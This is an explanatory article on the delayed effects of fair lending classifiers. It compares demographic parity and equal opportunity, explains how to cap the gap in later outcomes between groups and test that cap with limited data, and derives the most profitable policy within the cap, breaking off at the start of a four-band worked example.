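# Equalising the later effects of automated lending decisions across groups: how to set the limit, enforce it and count its cost

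## Why equal approval rates can leave groups unequally well off

A lending classifier is a program that sorts loan applicants into approvals and refusals. The lender usually fits a statistical model to the records of past borrowers, and the model gives each new applicant a score that rises with the chance of repayment. The lender then approves everyone who scores above a chosen cut-off. More generally, a *lending policy* is any rule that gives each applicant a probability of approval. A cut-off is a simple case, where the probability is zero below a certain score and one above it.

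United States law forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age and marital status, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). People who share such a characteristic form a protected group, and much of the research on fair classifiers compares the decisions that different groups receive. But a loan also affects the borrower after the decision. Someone who repays builds up a credit record, while someone who defaults may end up with a worse record than if the lender had refused. The *delayed impact* of a decision is a measured outcome for the applicant some time afterwards, such as a credit score or savings two years later. Two groups can have identical approval rates and quite different average delayed impacts, and sometimes the rule that equalises approvals causes the difference.

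### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

Demographic parity means equal approval rates across groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity as an alternative, which means equal approval rates among the applicants who would repay:

Demographic parity: Pr(approval | A) = Pr(approval | B)

Equal opportunity: Pr(approval | A, would repay) = Pr(approval | B, would repay)

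In a hypothetical example, group A makes up 18% of a lender's applicants and group B the other 82%, and scores fall into three bands.

| Score band | Chance of repayment | Group A, per 100 applicants | Group B, per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 10 | 60 |
| Middle | 70% | 20 | 20 |
| Low | 40% | 70 | 20 |

This lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so a loan breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80%. With no constraint, the lender approves only applicants in the high band, who make up 10 of every 100 applicants in A and 60 of every 100 in B.

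Demographic parity requires the lender to approve both groups at the same rate. The lender could cut B's approval rate to 10%, but nearly all the profit comes from B's high band. The most profitable common rate is 60%. To reach it in group A, the lender approves everyone in the high and middle bands and 30 people from the low band, most of whom will default.

Equal opportunity, which equalises approval rates among applicants who would repay, gives a different result. Of every 100 applicants in A, 51 would repay a loan (9 from the high band, 14 from the middle and 28 from the low), compared with 76 in B. The unconstrained lender approves 9 of the 51 in A (18%) and 54 of the 76 in B (71%). The most profitable way to equalise these shares is to approve everyone in A's high and middle bands, including 23 of its 51 repayers, but only about 38 of the 60 high-band applicants in B. Both shares are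 then 45%.

Hardt and colleagues criticised demographic parity for two reasons. A lender can satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each, and this can happen without ill will if the lender has little data on one group. And if repayment rates differ between groups, parity rules out even a perfect predictor, one that approves exactly the people who will repay. Using American credit scores for four racial groups, they also calculated how much of the maximum profit a lender would keep under different rules if it broke even at 82% repayment. It kept 92.8% under equal opportunity, 69.8% under demographic parity and 99.3% with a single cut-off for everyone. These criticisms and calculations leave out how the loans affect the people who get them.

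### A model of one round of lending

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, took up that question with a model of a single round of lending. It has five ingredients:

- p_A(x) and p_B(x), the share of each group's applicants who have score x.
- ρ(x), the probability that an applicant with score x repays. It rises with x.
- τ_A(x) and τ_B(x), the lending policy: the probability that the lender approves an applicant with score x from each group.
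- u(x), the lender's expected profit on a loan at score x. If a repaid loan earns u₊ and a default loses u₋, then u(x) = u₊ρ(x) − u₋(1 − ρ(x)).
- D(x), the expected change in the borrower's own score. If repayment adds c₊ points and default takes away c₋, then D(x) = c₊ρ(x) − c₋(1 − ρ(x)).

Write I for the delayed impact, here the credit score after the round. Group A's mean change is then a weighted sum:

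ΔI_A = Σ_x p_A(x) τ_A(x) D(x)

This is the expected change at each score, multiplied by the share of the group with that score and by the chance of approval, then added up across all scores. The lender's profit is the same kind of sum, with u in place of D and each group weighted by its size.

The model makes two simplifications that matter later. First, ρ(x) does not depend on group, so the model treats applicants from A and B with equal scores as equally likely to repay. Second, it assumes that refusal leaves a score unchanged. Liu and colleagues concede that a refused application can lower a real credit score, though by much less than a default does, and they show how to add a term for refused applicants. Without that term, the harm of wrongful refusal still appears in the model as a widening gap between the groups.

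In the invented case, repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default subtracts 150. On average, a high-band loan therefore raises the score by 52.5 points (0.9 × 75 − 0.1 × 150), a middle-band loan raises it by 7.5, and a low-band loan lowers it by 60.

| Policy | Approval rate, A | Approval rate, B | Mean change, A | Mean change, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 10% | 60% | +5.25 | +31.5 |
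| Equal opportunity | 30% | 38% | +6.75 | +20.0 |
| Demographic parity | 60% | 60% | −11.25 | +31.5 |

Demographic parity leaves group A worse off than if the lender had refused every applicant in the group. It widens the gap between the two groups' mean changes from about 26 points with no constraint to about 43. Equal opportunity narrows the gap to 13 points, mostly by lending less to group B. Compared with no constraint, A's mean change rises by 1.5 points and B's falls by 11.5.

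### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues plot a group's mean score change against its approval rate and call the result the outcome curve. An approval rate alone does not determine who gets the loans, so they first show that the right policies to consider are cut-offs, which approve applicants from the highest score down. If u and D both rise with the score, a cut-off gives the highest profit and the highest mean score change for the group at any given approval rate.

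If the lender raises the approval rate β slightly, the newly approved applicants all have scores at the cut-off, Q(β). The group's mean changes by the extra share of people approved times D(Q(β)), so the slope of the curve at β is D(Q(β)). Raising β lowers the cut-off and brings in applicants who are less likely to repay, so the slope never rises as β grows and the curve is concave. Typically the curve climbs, flattens and then falls. It keeps climbing to the end only if even the riskiest applicant gains from a loan on average.

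In the invented case, group A's curve starts at zero, reaches +5.25 points at an approval rate of 10%, and peaks at +6.75 at 30%. It then falls by 0.6 points for each additional percentage point of approvals, returning to +5.25 at 32.5% and to zero at 41.25%.

The benchmark is the change in the group's mean score under an unconstrained, profit-maximising lender, which here is +5.25. Approval rates between 10% and 32.5% beat the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues call relative improvement. Rates outside that range cause relative harm, meaning that the group does worse than the benchmark even if its mean score still rises. Above 41.25% the mean score falls, which is active harm. Demographic parity causes active harm because its approval rate is 60%, well above that threshold.

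How far along the curve parity takes a group depends on the group's size. If group A makes up 30% of the applicants instead of 18% and nothing else changes, loans to A's low band have a larger effect on the lender's profit. The most profitable common rate then drops from 60% to 30%, and demographic parity puts A exactly at the peak of its curve. Liu and colleagues prove the general result. When the protected group is small, the common rate is close to the rate that suits the larger group. If the protected group's mean score would fall at that rate, parity does active harm when the group's share of the population is below some threshold. At some larger shares, parity brings relative improvement.

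Equal opportunity can overshoot in the same way, and neither criterion is safer in every setting. Liu and colleagues found cases in which parity harms and equal opportunity helps, and cases in which the reverse is true. Equal opportunity can also undershoot, which parity never does as long as the unconstrained lender approves a smaller share of the protected group. This happens when repayment probabilities vary widely within the protected group. Suppose that of every 100 applicants in A, 20 repay with probability 95% and 80 with probability 5%. In B, 40 repay with probability 90% and 60 with probability 70%. The lender from before approves 20% of A and 40% of B, which is 83% of A's repayers but only 46% of B's. If A is the minority, the cheapest way to equalise those shares of repayers is to cut A's approval rate to about 11%.

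Liu and colleagues show that both criteria do good under a wider range of conditions when a lender systematically underestimates the protected group's scores. Such a lender lends the group too little under every policy, so it can raise approvals further before the extra loans do harm.

### Why the unconstrained lender does no active harm

In the invented case, the policy with no fairness constraint raised group A's mean score slightly. This follows from Liu and colleagues' assumption, made throughout, that the lender is stricter than the borrower's interest requires. Formally, u(x) > 0 implies D(x) > 0, so every loan that is profitable in expectation also raises the borrower's expected score. With the linear formulas above, the condition is u₋/u₊ > c₋/c₊. The invented lender loses four times as much from a default as it gains from a repayment, so it requires at least an 80% chance of repayment.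 The borrower's score falls by twice as much after a default as it rises after a repayment, so it rises on average if the chance of repayment is above 150/225, or 67%.

A profit-maximising lender approves only people with u(x) of at least zero, and its profit is the same whether or not it approves those at exactly zero. By the assumption, D(x) is positive for everyone on whom the lender expects a profit. ΔI_A is then a sum of terms none of which is negative, so it cannot be negative either. The lender also stops before the peak of the outcome curve. A fairness constraint moves it to the right, which is good for the group up to a point.

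The assumption is reasonable for an ordinary loan, where the lender risks the principal and can earn only the interest. It fails when a lender loses only as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. That lender breaks even at a 50% chance of repayment, so its loans to people with a chance between 50% and 67% make money on average while lowering those people's expected scores. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) calls such scores extractive candidates. The assumption excludes this case, in which the lender profits from the borrower's decline, without showing that it doesn't occur. It also guarantees little, since a lender that refuses everyone in a group does no active harm in this sense either.

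Jabbari and Wang use the term "investment candidates" for people between the two break-even points (67% to 80% in the invented case), who would gain from a loan on which the lender expects a loss. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, argue that lending to some of them can pay for itself. A loan at the lender's break-even point costs it nothing on average. If the borrower repays, their score rises and the next loan to them is profitable; if they default, the lender refuses them next time and loses nothing further. They tested this on the same kind of credit data, with score changes of +75 for repayment and −150 for default, and an assumed 50-point drop for refusal. The profit-maximising cut-off for Black applicants was about 655. For cut-offs between there and roughly 580, some more generous policy would, in hindsight, have been at least as good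 for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for one of them. Borrowers' scores benefit from the extra lending only while the marginal applicant's chance of repaying stays above 67%.

### The simulation on 2003 credit scores

Liu and colleagues ran their model on real score distributions. The Federal Reserve had combined the anonymous credit records of 301,536 Americans, drawn in June 2003 and updated in December 2004, with demographic data from the Social Security Administration. The scores are TransUnion TransRisk scores, which run from 300 to 850. People counted as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Liu and colleagues compared Black and white non-Hispanic people, setting the two groups at 18% and 82% of the population. They assumed that a borrower's score rises 75 points after repayment and falls 150 after default.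 They modelled two lenders, which lose four times and ten times as much on a default as they earn on a repaid loan.

Demographic parity lowered the Black group's mean score when the ratio was 4, while equal opportunity and plain profit maximisation raised it by similar amounts. When the ratio was 10, none of the three policies lowered it.

Parity is therefore safer when the lender is stricter. At a ratio of 10, the lender needs a 91% chance of repayment, compared with 80% at a ratio of 4. It approves fewer white applicants, so it can match their approval rate with fewer loans to Black applicants who are likely to default. Without a fairness constraint, the stricter lender also falls further below the level of lending that would be best for borrowers, which leaves more room for a fairness criterion to help. The shortened version of *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, published a year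 later under the same title (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2019), gives only the ratio of 4, so anyone who reads it alone will get a worse impression of parity.

The score distributions and default rates are data, but the score changes of +75 for repayment and −150 for default are assumptions, and the result depends on them. If a default lowered a score by only 75 points, borrowers with more than a 50% chance of repaying would gain points on average, and active harm would start at a much higher approval rate.

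Another problem is that the model counts a default on any account, yet treats the whole 150-point drop as an effect of the new loan. Somebody who stops paying an old credit card may well have done so without the new loan. Hardt and colleagues, working from the same sample, note that a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans, corresponds to an 18% chance of default on some account but only about a 2% chance on an individual new loan. The formula for D gives an expected gain of 34.5 points at 18% and 70.5 at 2%. The simulation's definition of default therefore probably leads it to overstate the damage that lending does.

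The model uses a single repayment curve, ρ(x), for both groups. The Federal Reserve's findings contradict this: Black borrowers did worse on their accounts, on average, than other borrowers with similar scores, even after it allowed for location and an estimate of income, though it had no data on differences in employment experience. Liu and colleagues gave each group its own curve in the simulation, and they add that the mismatch might instead arise because the scores measure the two groups differently.

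I would not be able to tell from these numbers whether any actual lender in 2003 would have hurt Black borrowers by adopting parity.

 The simulation does establish that the harm is possible with realistic score distributions, and how it comes about.

Whether equal approval rates helped or hurt depended on the lender's loss ratio, the relative size of the groups and how many points a default takes off a borrower's credit score. None of these appears in the definition of demographic parity or of equal opportunity, so a lender can satisfy either one exactly and still not know which way its borrowers' scores will move. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, saw something similar in a simulation of repeated lending. A lender they trained under equal opportunity met the criterion early and then behaved like a plain profit-maximiser. When they instead penalised the difference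 in mean wealth between the groups, the lender closed the wealth gap and kept two-thirds of the maximum profit. Their simulated borrowers lose no wealth by defaulting, however, which makes generous lending look better than it otherwise would. A lender that cares about later effects therefore has to constrain them directly. It can aim to raise the disadvantaged group's mean outcome as far as a fixed loss of profit allows, as Liu and colleagues suggest, or it can estimate each group's mean later outcome and cap the absolute difference between the two.

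## Choosing the effect to equalise and writing the limit

Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, write such a cap for a bank whose applicants belong to group A or group B:

g = |E[I | group A] − E[I | group B]| − ε

The bank may use a lending policy if g is at most 0.

I is the delayed impact, on a scale where higher is better. In their example it is an applicant's savings rate two years after the bank's decision. E[I | group A] is the average value of I expected among group A's applicants under the policy, including those it refuses. The vertical bars give the absolute difference between the two groups' averages, called the *impact gap*. The *tolerance* ε is the largest impact gap that counts as approximately equal. Suppose a policy would leave A's applicants saving 6% of their income on average and B's 9%. The impact gap is 3 percentage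 points, so the bank must reject the policy if the tolerance is 2 points (g = 1), but the policy passes if the tolerance is 4 (g = −1).

Nobody can observe g directly, because the averages cover everyone the policy might ever apply to and the bank has only a sample of past applicants. Weber and colleagues therefore place a requirement on the procedure that picks the policy:

Pr(g ≤ 0 for the policy returned) ≥ 1 − δ

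The *error limit* δ caps how often an unlucky sample may lead to an unacceptable policy. In the paper's experiments δ is 0.1, so a bank that repeated the whole exercise on many fresh samples would get an unacceptable policy at most one time in ten. δ is not a share of borrowers, and it does not limit the size of the gap when the procedure errs. The procedure (described below) can return No Solution Found when it cannot show with enough confidence that any policy meets the limit on the gap. That result counts as acceptable, so a procedure that never returns a policy still satisfies the requirement.

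### Which outcome, and how long to wait

Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, separate the outcome a decision-maker wants to maximise from the outcome used to judge fairness. In their insurance data, these are the company's revenue and the customer's welfare. A lender that uses default as I mixes the two, because default is primarily the lender's own loss. Using default also means that refusing a whole group gives that group the best possible result in the formula, since only people with loans can default.

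A credit score is easier to work with because most refused applicants have one too. But it measures how safe a person is to lend to, and it goes up when someone repays a loan that did them no good. The debt-to-income ratio needs a minus sign, since lower is better, and a new loan worsens it at once, so someone who took out a sensible mortgage two years ago may look worse off than someone the bank refused. The savings rate is probably closest to what people mean by financial well-being, but to use it the bank has to collect figures from people it refused, who have little reason to reply.

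Choosing how long to wait before measuring the effect involves a similar compromise. After six months, few borrowers have had time to default, and a loan that paid for training may not yet have led to a raise. After ten years, wider economic conditions may matter more than the loan, as Liu and colleagues warn. They suggest considering the period after which the lender would review and redesign its system anyway. Long waits also mean older data, since a record with a five-year outcome describes a decision made at least five years ago. This matters because Weber and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the world has not changed since the bank collected its records.

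The formula compares means, but Weber and colleagues note that it could use other summaries, such as the median for noisy data or the average among the worst-off few per cent where the main worry is severe loss. The median would work badly in the invented case from the previous section. The median applicant in group A has a change of zero under both maximum profit and demographic parity, so the median would not show the damage that parity does to A's mean score.

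### Levels and gains

Weber and colleagues' savings rate is a *level*, the outcome itself, while Liu and colleagues' score change is a *gain*, the part of the outcome that the decision caused. Choosing one or the other can change whether a policy meets the limit. Suppose the tolerance is 10 points and, without any loans, the mean score in two years would be 640 for group A and 660 for group B.

| Policy | Gain, A | Gain, B | Later score, A | Later score, B | Gap in gains | Gap in levels |
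|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | +15 | +15 | 655 | 675 | 0 | 20 |
| Tilted towards A | +20 | +5 | 660 | 665 | 15 | 5 |

The even policy satisfies a limit on gains but not one on levels, while the tilted policy satisfies only the limit on levels. The gap in levels is the difference the groups would have had anyway plus the difference in their gains, so equal gains preserve the gap the groups started with. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) starts from equal expected gains and then extends the measure to levels. It adds an imaginary earlier period in which both groups have the same qualifications, so that it can count the initial gap as one more gain.

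A limit on levels may be impossible to meet. In the invented case, lending can raise group A's mean score by at most 6.75 points. If A would otherwise trail B by 60 points, no policy can bring the gap below 53.25 without lowering B's scores. Bian and colleagues face the same difficulty when they try to equalise outcomes between people with identical features, because a policy can only move an outcome between the results of approval and refusal. One condition they consider is that the better decision leaves people in either group at least as well off as the worse decision leaves similar people in the other. If this holds, some mix of approvals and refusals can make the averages equal.

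Palit and colleagues closed the gap in the level of mean wealth, but in their simulation only loans changed anyone's wealth. An actual lender has far less influence over its applicants' finances, so gains in wealth seem the fairer measure for a limit on a single lender. Levels make more sense for a public lender whose purpose is to narrow an inherited gap.

Gains are harder to measure than levels because the change in someone's score between application and follow-up includes any change that would have happened without the decision. Lear and Zhang simulate scores that drift up or down regardless of what the bank does, and treat the gap that would appear if the bank refused everyone as a separate component. A lender has to subtract that component to find the gap its decisions caused.

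It also has to decide what effect refusal has on an applicant, because that assumption determines which of the two policies looks more equal. If refusal counts as zero, the invented lender's impact gap is 26.3 points under maximum profit and 42.8 under demographic parity. If each refused applicant instead lost 50 points, the gap under maximum profit would be 51.3, because the lender refuses many more people in A than in B. The gap under parity would stay at 42.8.

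### Whose impact counts

Weber and colleagues let the user restrict the average to applicants who meet some condition. The user might, for example, count only applicants who would repay, by analogy with equal opportunity. The table shows the gap in gains between the invented lender's groups, in points, for three choices of whom to count. Refusal again counts as a gain of zero.

| Policy | All applicants | Applicants who would repay | Approved applicants |
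|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 26.3 | 40.1 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity | 13.2 | 0 | 30.0 |
| Demographic parity | 42.8 | 1.8 | 71.3 |

If the limit counts only people who would repay, demographic parity looks nearly perfect, even though it lowers group A's mean score by 11.25 points. Each of these people gains 75 points from a loan and nothing from a refusal, so the gap between the groups' average gains is 75 times the gap between their approval rates. The limit then becomes the same as equal opportunity and ignores the people whom default would hurt. The lender also doesn't know which refused applicants would have repaid. Counting only approved applicants instead would leave out everyone the lender refused.

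The average effect over all applicants is the best default, but it leaves out people who never apply. Under Palit and colleagues' equal-opportunity lender, the difference in approval rates between men and women fell to 0.01, but men, who started out wealthier, filed four times as many applications as women and received four times as many loans per person. Where application rates differ that much, a lender that cares about the whole group should divide the total effect by the group's population.

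A stricter alternative is to compare only people with the same recorded features, as Bian and colleagues do. This reveals cases where equal decisions lead to unequal results, for example because one group's insurance claims take longer to process. It does not detect gaps caused by differences in the groups' features, and the invented lender's gap arises entirely from such differences.

### Difference or ratio, and more than two groups

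Researchers use both differences and ratios to compare approval decisions. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) gives a bank example of each. The ratio of two groups' approval rates should be close to 1, and the difference in approval rates among people who would repay should be close to 0. Ratios suit approval rates, which have a natural zero and can't be negative, but they suit later effects poorly. If group A's mean credit score is 600 and B's is 660, the ratio is 0.91, but it falls to 0.83 if we count only points above 300, where the scale starts. Ratios work even less well for gains, which can be negative. Under demographic parity the invented groups gain −11.25 and +31.5 points, and their ratio of −0.36 has no useful meaning.

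Ratios also magnify differences between small numbers. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a model, fitted to data from the lending platform Lending Club, that flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest. It flagged under 4% of each group, so the difference was less than 3 percentage points and a five-point limit would have allowed it. A fairness adjustment then brought the ratio to 0.97, but the model now flagged about 40% of each group, twice the actual default rate. Both the ratio and the difference can therefore look good after a change that hurts every group about equally.

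The absolute value hides which group is behind. Palit and colleagues used two training methods to raise the mean wealth of whichever group was worse off, and ended with wealth gaps of about 3,200 and 3,100. Under one method men's wealth had grown ten times as much as women's, and under the other the reverse was true. A lender concerned only that group A might fall behind can drop the absolute value and cap E[I | group B] − E[I | group A]. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) takes this one-sided approach and specifies the adverse direction in advance.

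With more than two groups, the limit extends naturally to every pair. Four groups make six pairs, and the six limits together cap the difference between the highest and lowest group means at ε. Comparing each group with one reference group takes only three limits, but two of the other groups could then have means ε above and ε below the reference group's, 2ε apart. Weber and colleagues' guarantee applies to each limit separately, so the chances of error can add up. With δ = 0.1 for each of six limits, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 60%. A lender that wants to keep this chance to 0.1 overall can set δ = 1/60 for each limit.

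Small groups are harder to handle. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* also compares racial groups with white respondents in US census survey data, leaving out groups with fewer than 30 test records. The ratio for Pacific Islanders moved from 0.72 to 1.03 after the adjustment, but the group had only 33 people, so each person changes its rate by about three percentage points.

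### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance has the same units as the outcome. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) gives the example of ε = 0.05 for a yes-or-no classifier, which permits group rates of 60% and 56% but not 60% and 52%. If the outcome were a credit score, the same 0.05 would limit the gap between groups to a twentieth of a point.

The gap under the current policy is a sensible starting point for choosing the tolerance. For the invented profit-maximiser it is 26.3 points, so a tolerance of 30 would change nothing and a tolerance of 13 would roughly halve it. Narrowing a gap can involve a much smaller trade-off than closing it, though half of a very large gap may still be large. In simulations reported in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026), a tolerance of half the maximum gap removed almost half the original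 gap and added about a quarter as much prediction error as exact parity did. Those limits applied to a model's predictions, so the figures may not carry over to later effects.

The tolerance should also reflect the smallest difference that matters to a borrower. If interest rates in some market change at every 20 points of credit score, an average gap of 2 points will rarely affect what anybody pays. But an average can hide large differences for a few people, since a gap of 5 points could mean 5 points for each person or 100 points for one person in twenty. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* separates the gaps an auditor can detect from the gaps that are unacceptable, and fixes the tolerance beforehand. With a million records, a lender can detect a gap of half a point that no borrower would notice. A lender that sets the tolerance after seeing the results can choose one that its policy already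 meets.

Most lenders will have the opposite problem of too few records. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the two methods Weber and colleagues use, gives a margin of error from nothing more than the range of the outcome. For a group of m applicants whose outcomes span a range R, the margin around the sample mean is:

R × √(ln(4/δ) / 2m)

With this margin for each of two groups, the chance that either true mean lies outside its margin is at most δ. In the invented case, score changes run from −150 to +75, so R is 225. With δ = 0.1 and 1,000 applicants in each group, the margins are 9.7 points each, or 19.3 together. A lender that measured a gap of zero could therefore not rule out a true gap of 19 points. Even with a measured gap of zero, it would need about 15,000 applicants per group to support a tolerance of 5 points.

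Weber and colleagues' other method, based on Student's t-test, usually gives narrower margins. For the invented profit-maximiser, they add up to about 5 points with 1,000 applicants per group, provided that the sample means are roughly normally distributed. These figures are for a policy already in use. To judge a new policy, the lender has to reweight old records, which typically widens the margins.

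In Hoeffding's formula, tightening δ adds far fewer applicants than tightening the margin ε. Cutting δ from 0.1 to 0.01 requires 62% more applicants, while halving ε requires four times as many. The lender needs especially many applicants when the tolerance is just above the true gap of the policy it hopes to use. If that gap is 9.9 points and the tolerance is 10, the margin has to shrink to a tenth of a point, which takes some 37 million applicants per group. *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (2026) analyses the general case. It calls a tolerance critical if the best acceptable policy can change at that value, and shows that tolerances close to a critical one take a lot of data to verify.

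If the margin of error is larger than the smallest difference that matters, it is better to collect more records, and to accept No Solution Found for the time being, than to raise ε until the data suffice. Raising ε would make the limit loosest for small groups, about which the lender knows least.

### Why equal approval does not close the gap

A group's mean gain is its approval rate β multiplied by d, the average gain per approved loan. The gap in gains therefore splits into two parts:

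(β_B − β_A) × (d_A + d_B)/2 + (d_B − d_A) × (β_A + β_B)/2

The expression before the plus sign is the part due to approval rates, weighted by the two groups' average gain per loan. The rest is due to the difference in gain per loan, weighted by the average approval rate. For the invented lender:

| Policy | Approval rate, A and B | Gain per loan, A and B | Part due to approval rates | Part due to gain per loan | Total gap |
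|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 10%, 60% | 52.5, 52.5 | 26.3 | 0 | 26.3 |
| Equal opportunity | 30%, 38% | 22.5, 52.5 | 3.0 | 10.2 | 13.2 |
| Demographic parity | 60%, 60% | −18.8, 52.5 | 0 | 42.8 | 42.8 |

Demographic parity removes the part of the gap due to approval rates, but lending to A's low band under this rule makes the group's average gain per loan negative. The part due to gain per loan rises from zero to 42.8 points, which is more than the original gap.

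Lear and Zhang derive a similar product, in which the direct effect of a policy on a person is the probability of approval times the benefit of being approved. They use it to examine benefit fairness, a rule under which people from different groups who would benefit equally have equal chances of approval. The profit-maximiser in the table obeys this rule, because it approves everyone who would gain 52.5 points and refuses everyone else, whatever their group. The gap is still 26.3 points, because 60% of B's applicants would gain that much, compared with only 10% of A's. Lear and Zhang point out that benefit fairness removes the direct gap when both groups have the same distribution of benefits, but can conflict with removing it when the distributions differ.

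### A cap on the gap or a floor under one group

The absolute difference appears in an appendix to Weber and colleagues' paper, as one of several extensions. Their main form is a minimum for a single group:

g = floor − E[I | group A]

(They call the floor a tolerance, but here "tolerance" always means ε.) A natural floor is the group's average under the current policy, so that the new policy cannot leave the group worse off. Their experiments used two floors of this kind, one for Black and one for white young people in data on US foster care. They did not test a limit on the absolute difference, so their results are not direct evidence that a lender could meet such a limit with a similar amount of data.

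A lender can meet a floor on one group's gain and still exceed a cap on the difference between groups. The invented profit-maximising lender gives group A a gain of 5.25 points, so it meets a floor set at that level. But group B gains 26.3 points more than A, so the lender would fail a 15-point cap on the difference. Equal opportunity meets both limits, and demographic parity meets neither.

Valdrighi and colleagues compared two related objectives, minimising the burden of refusal on the worse-off group and minimising the absolute difference in that burden between groups. The first never lowered either group's approval rate, while the second could lower the better-off group's. Palit and colleagues tried three objectives based on wealth: the sum of the two groups' means, the smaller mean, and the difference between the means. Only penalising the difference closed the gap, since the smaller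 mean does not depend on how far ahead the other group is. A lender that wants to protect each group and also limit the gap can set a floor for each group along with the cap on the difference.

The floors matter because a lender can meet a cap on the gap in gains by refusing every applicant. Both groups then gain zero, so the impact gap is zero and g equals −ε. This policy passes at any tolerance, and the lender needs no data to prove it. Without a floor, the lender's only reason to make loans is profit. A later section covers less obvious harmful ways to comply.

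## The most profitable lending policy within the limit

After a lender chooses an outcome and a tolerance ε, many approval policies will keep the impact gap within ε, but they differ widely in profit. To find the most profitable one, we assume for now that the lender knows its expected profit u(x) and the borrower's expected score change D(x) at every score x. In practice the lender has to estimate D(x), which is the harder part of the job.

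### The linear programme

Write g_A and g_B for the two groups' shares of all applicants (the g without a subscript in the previous section was something else, the gap minus the tolerance). In the one-step model of Liu and colleagues, the lender picks an approval probability for each group at each score in order to

maximise g_A Σ_x p_A(x) τ_A(x) u(x) + g_B Σ_x p_B(x) τ_B(x) u(x)

subject to −ε ≤ Σ_x p_B(x) τ_B(x) D(x) − Σ_x p_A(x) τ_A(x) D(x) ≤ ε

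with every τ between 0 and 1.

The first line is the profit per applicant. The middle expression in the second line is B's mean gain minus A's, and the two inequalities around it keep its absolute value within the limit. The unknowns are the approval probabilities. Each is only multiplied by a fixed number and added to the others, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly. With two groups and credit scores from 300 to 850, there are 1,102 unknowns, a small number for such software.

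The same programme covers the variants from the previous section. Jabbari and Wang cap the gap in levels, so they add the groups' starting difference to the middle expression. They also use a linear-programme solver. If refusal also changes an applicant's score, D(x) becomes the effect of approval minus the effect of refusal, and the middle expression includes a constant for what would happen if the lender refused everyone.

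### The rule with a multiplier

A solver returns a list of approval probabilities without explaining them. The explanation comes from putting a price on the gap. Suppose that B gains more than A when there is no limit, and that the difference exceeds ε. Let m be a price in units of profit per point of gap, and let the lender maximise

profit − m × (B's mean gain − A's mean gain − ε)

Now collect the terms for each group and score. Approving applicants from A with score x contributes g_A u(x) + m D(x), multiplied by the share p_A(x) of the group with that score. Approving applicants from B contributes g_B u(x) − m D(x), multiplied by p_B(x). No term contains more than one approval probability, so the lender can settle each one separately: approve if the contribution is positive and refuse if it is negative. Dividing by the group's share of applicants gives the rule:

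Approve in A if u(x) + (m/g_A) D(x) > 0

Approve in B if u(x) − (m/g_B) D(x) > 0

If the expression is zero at some score, the lender may approve any fraction of the people with that score. It chooses m and that fraction so that the gap equals ε.

The chosen policy is the most profitable one within the limit. For any other policy whose gap is at most ε, the bracket in the priced objective is zero or negative, so the policy's profit is no higher than its priced objective. That priced objective is no higher than the chosen policy's, which is the largest possible. The bracket is zero for the chosen policy, so its priced objective equals its profit.

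The multiplier m is also the rate at which profit would rise if the lender loosened the tolerance slightly. If the unconstrained policy already meets the limit, m is zero and both lines of the rule reduce to u(x) > 0. If A gains more than B to begin with, the plus and minus signs swap.

*Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2023) derives a closely related rule for assigning housing to homeless people in Los Angeles. It caps the difference in expected outcomes between every pair of racial groups, and it also divides each group's multiplier by the group's share of the population. The planner maximises the same outcome that the cap applies to, so the multiplier only scales a person's predicted outcome up if their group is behind and down if it is ahead. The planner then subtracts a penalty for using scarce housing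 and picks the option with the highest result. A lender has two different quantities, u and D, and the multiplier sets how much weight D gets relative to u.

Their version also covers more than two groups. Each pair of groups has its own multiplier, which is zero unless the gap between them is exactly at the limit. A group's overall adjustment is the sum of its multipliers with the groups it leads minus the sum of its multipliers with the groups it trails. A group in the middle, whose gap with every other group is below the limit, gets no adjustment.

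Under Liu and colleagues' assumption of a strict lender, no loan to someone with a negative D(x) is profitable in expectation. Neither term in group A's rule can then be positive for such a person, so the lender refuses them however large m becomes. Unlike demographic parity, a cap on the gap in gains therefore cannot lead the lender to make loans that lower the mean score of the group that is behind.

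### A worked example with four score bands

A new hypothetical lender has the same loss ratio of 4 and the same score changes of +75 and −150 as before. If a repaid loan earns a profit of 1 and r is the chance of repayment, the expected profit per loan is u = 5r − 4 and the expected score change is D = 225r − 150. Group A makes up 20% of applicants and group B makes up 80%.

| Chance of repayment | Expected profit, u | Expected score change, D | Share of A | Share of B |
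|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.50 | −37.50 | 30% | 10% |
| 75% | −0.25 | +18.75 | 30% | 20% |
| 85% | +0.25 | +41.25 | 20% | 30% |
| 95% | +0.75 | +63.75 | 20% | 40% |

With no limit, the lender approves the top two bands in both groups. Group A's mean gain is 0.2 × 41.25 + 0.2 × 63.75 = 21.0 points. Group B's is 37.9, so the gap is 16.9. People in the 75% band are what Jabbari and Wang call investment candidates, because they would gain from loans that are unprofitable for the lender.

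Only four changes to this policy would narrow the gap. The table prices each of them, with profit measured per applicant across both groups.

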